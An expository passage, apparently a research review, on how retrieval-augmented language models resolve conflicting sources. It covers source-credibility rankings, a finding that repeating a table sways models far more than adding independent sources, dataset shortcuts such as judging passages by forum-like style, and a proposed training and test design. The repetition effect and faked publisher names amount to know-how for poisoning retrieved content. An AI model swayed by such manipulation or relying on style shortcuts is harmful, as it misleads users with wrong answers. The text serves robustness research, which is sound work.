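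In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources models prefer. They showed 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing, so that stored knowledge could not interfere, and attributed each table to a made-up source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. This ranking is sensible for many questions, but Schuster and colleagues note that no ranking is right in every context, since institutions can be wrong or captured by outside interests. A hoaxer can also fake a publisher's name, so the search system would need to verify the source and supply its name separately from the page's text.

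### Agreement among independent passages

Agreement is strong evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each source is right 80% of the time. If three independent sources give one answer and a fourth gives the other, the majority answer has a 94% chance of being right (odds of 16 to 1). If the three are copies of one article, they count as a single source, and the odds are even.

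Schuster and colleagues found that models do not make this distinction. Their test paired a government agency's table with a conflicting claim from social media users, whom the models had trusted less.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift from the original preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
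| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

Showing the table twice made every model prefer the social media claim, even though the second copy added no evidence. Naming a second user without repeating the table had little effect. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

Training can reduce the effect of repetition. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it was not. Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference between sources. The model learned to ignore copies, which is easier than working out whether two differently worded articles come from the same press release.

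Even a correct count of independent sources would work against real updates, which start with few.

### What the preference datasets leave out

Most preference datasets contain few of these clues, so models trained on them get little practice in using them.

| Training data | Clues to which source is right | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA with half its passages true, as used for Knowledgeable-R1 | Confidence in the stored answer, marks of editing | Publication dates, publishers, competing passages |
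| Real conflicts from Natural Questions, as used for RPO | Confidence, agreement among retrieved passages | Different publishers, if all the passages come from Wikipedia |
| CR-DPO's pairs | Confidence, plausibility, writing style | Agreement, since each question has one passage |
| SCOPE's matched pairs (Sun and colleagues) | Working through the problem | Facts that the model could not know without the passage |

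KnowPO is not in the table because its labels depend on whether a passage is relevant, not on whether it is true.

A model trained with CR-DPO could have learned to judge passages by their writing style. One of the four training sets, RedditQA, takes its wrong passages from Reddit posts and its correct ones from verified web sources, so a model could score well by distrusting anything that reads like a forum post. This shortcut seems to explain little of the improvement, since leaving RedditQA out of training lowered the score on that set by only 1.4 points.

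### A training set and a test

A training set for choosing between sources would need cases in which the text alone does not give away the answer but other clues do. Developers could build one as follows:

1. Collect facts that have changed since the model's release, such as who leads a country, and similar facts that have not changed.
2. Have one program write a true report of each change and, in the same wording, a false report of a change for each fact that stayed the same. The false reports then carry no special marks of editing.
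3. Add outdated documents. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a suitable recipe, in which a model writes each document as if it were current and its date is the only sign that it is old.
4. Attach dates, publishers and further passages. Each clue should point to the right answer more often than not, but never always, and the clues should vary independently so that the model can't rely on just one.
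5. Mark the correct answer as preferred. Where the clues are missing or cancel out, prefer a response that gives both answers and explains why it can't choose between them.

These pairs would also teach the model the new facts, because training it to prefer "Fujimori" makes that answer more likely with or without a passage. The test therefore needs different facts that date from after the training set was completed.

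The test would pair a true report that one fact had changed with a false report that another had. As in Minder and colleagues' test of switching, a model would get credit only for answering both questions correctly. A model that always followed the passage or always answered from memory would score zero, and one that chose between them at random would score 25%. Running the test in three versions would show what the model had learned.

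| Version of the test | Model that uses the clues | Model that learned the base rate | Model that learned marks of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program wrote both reports, clues attached | High | Low | Low |
| Same reports, clues removed | Low | Low | Low |
| Real article against one with a swapped name, no clues | Low | Low | High |

Developers should also vary the share of wrong passages, for example from half to one in twenty. A model that has learned to select should accept right passages far more often than wrong ones at both rates. Its answers should not change when someone swaps the collection dates or adds copies of an article. The test should also include mistakes and hoaxes written by people, because a model could pass everything else by learning to recognize text generated by one program.
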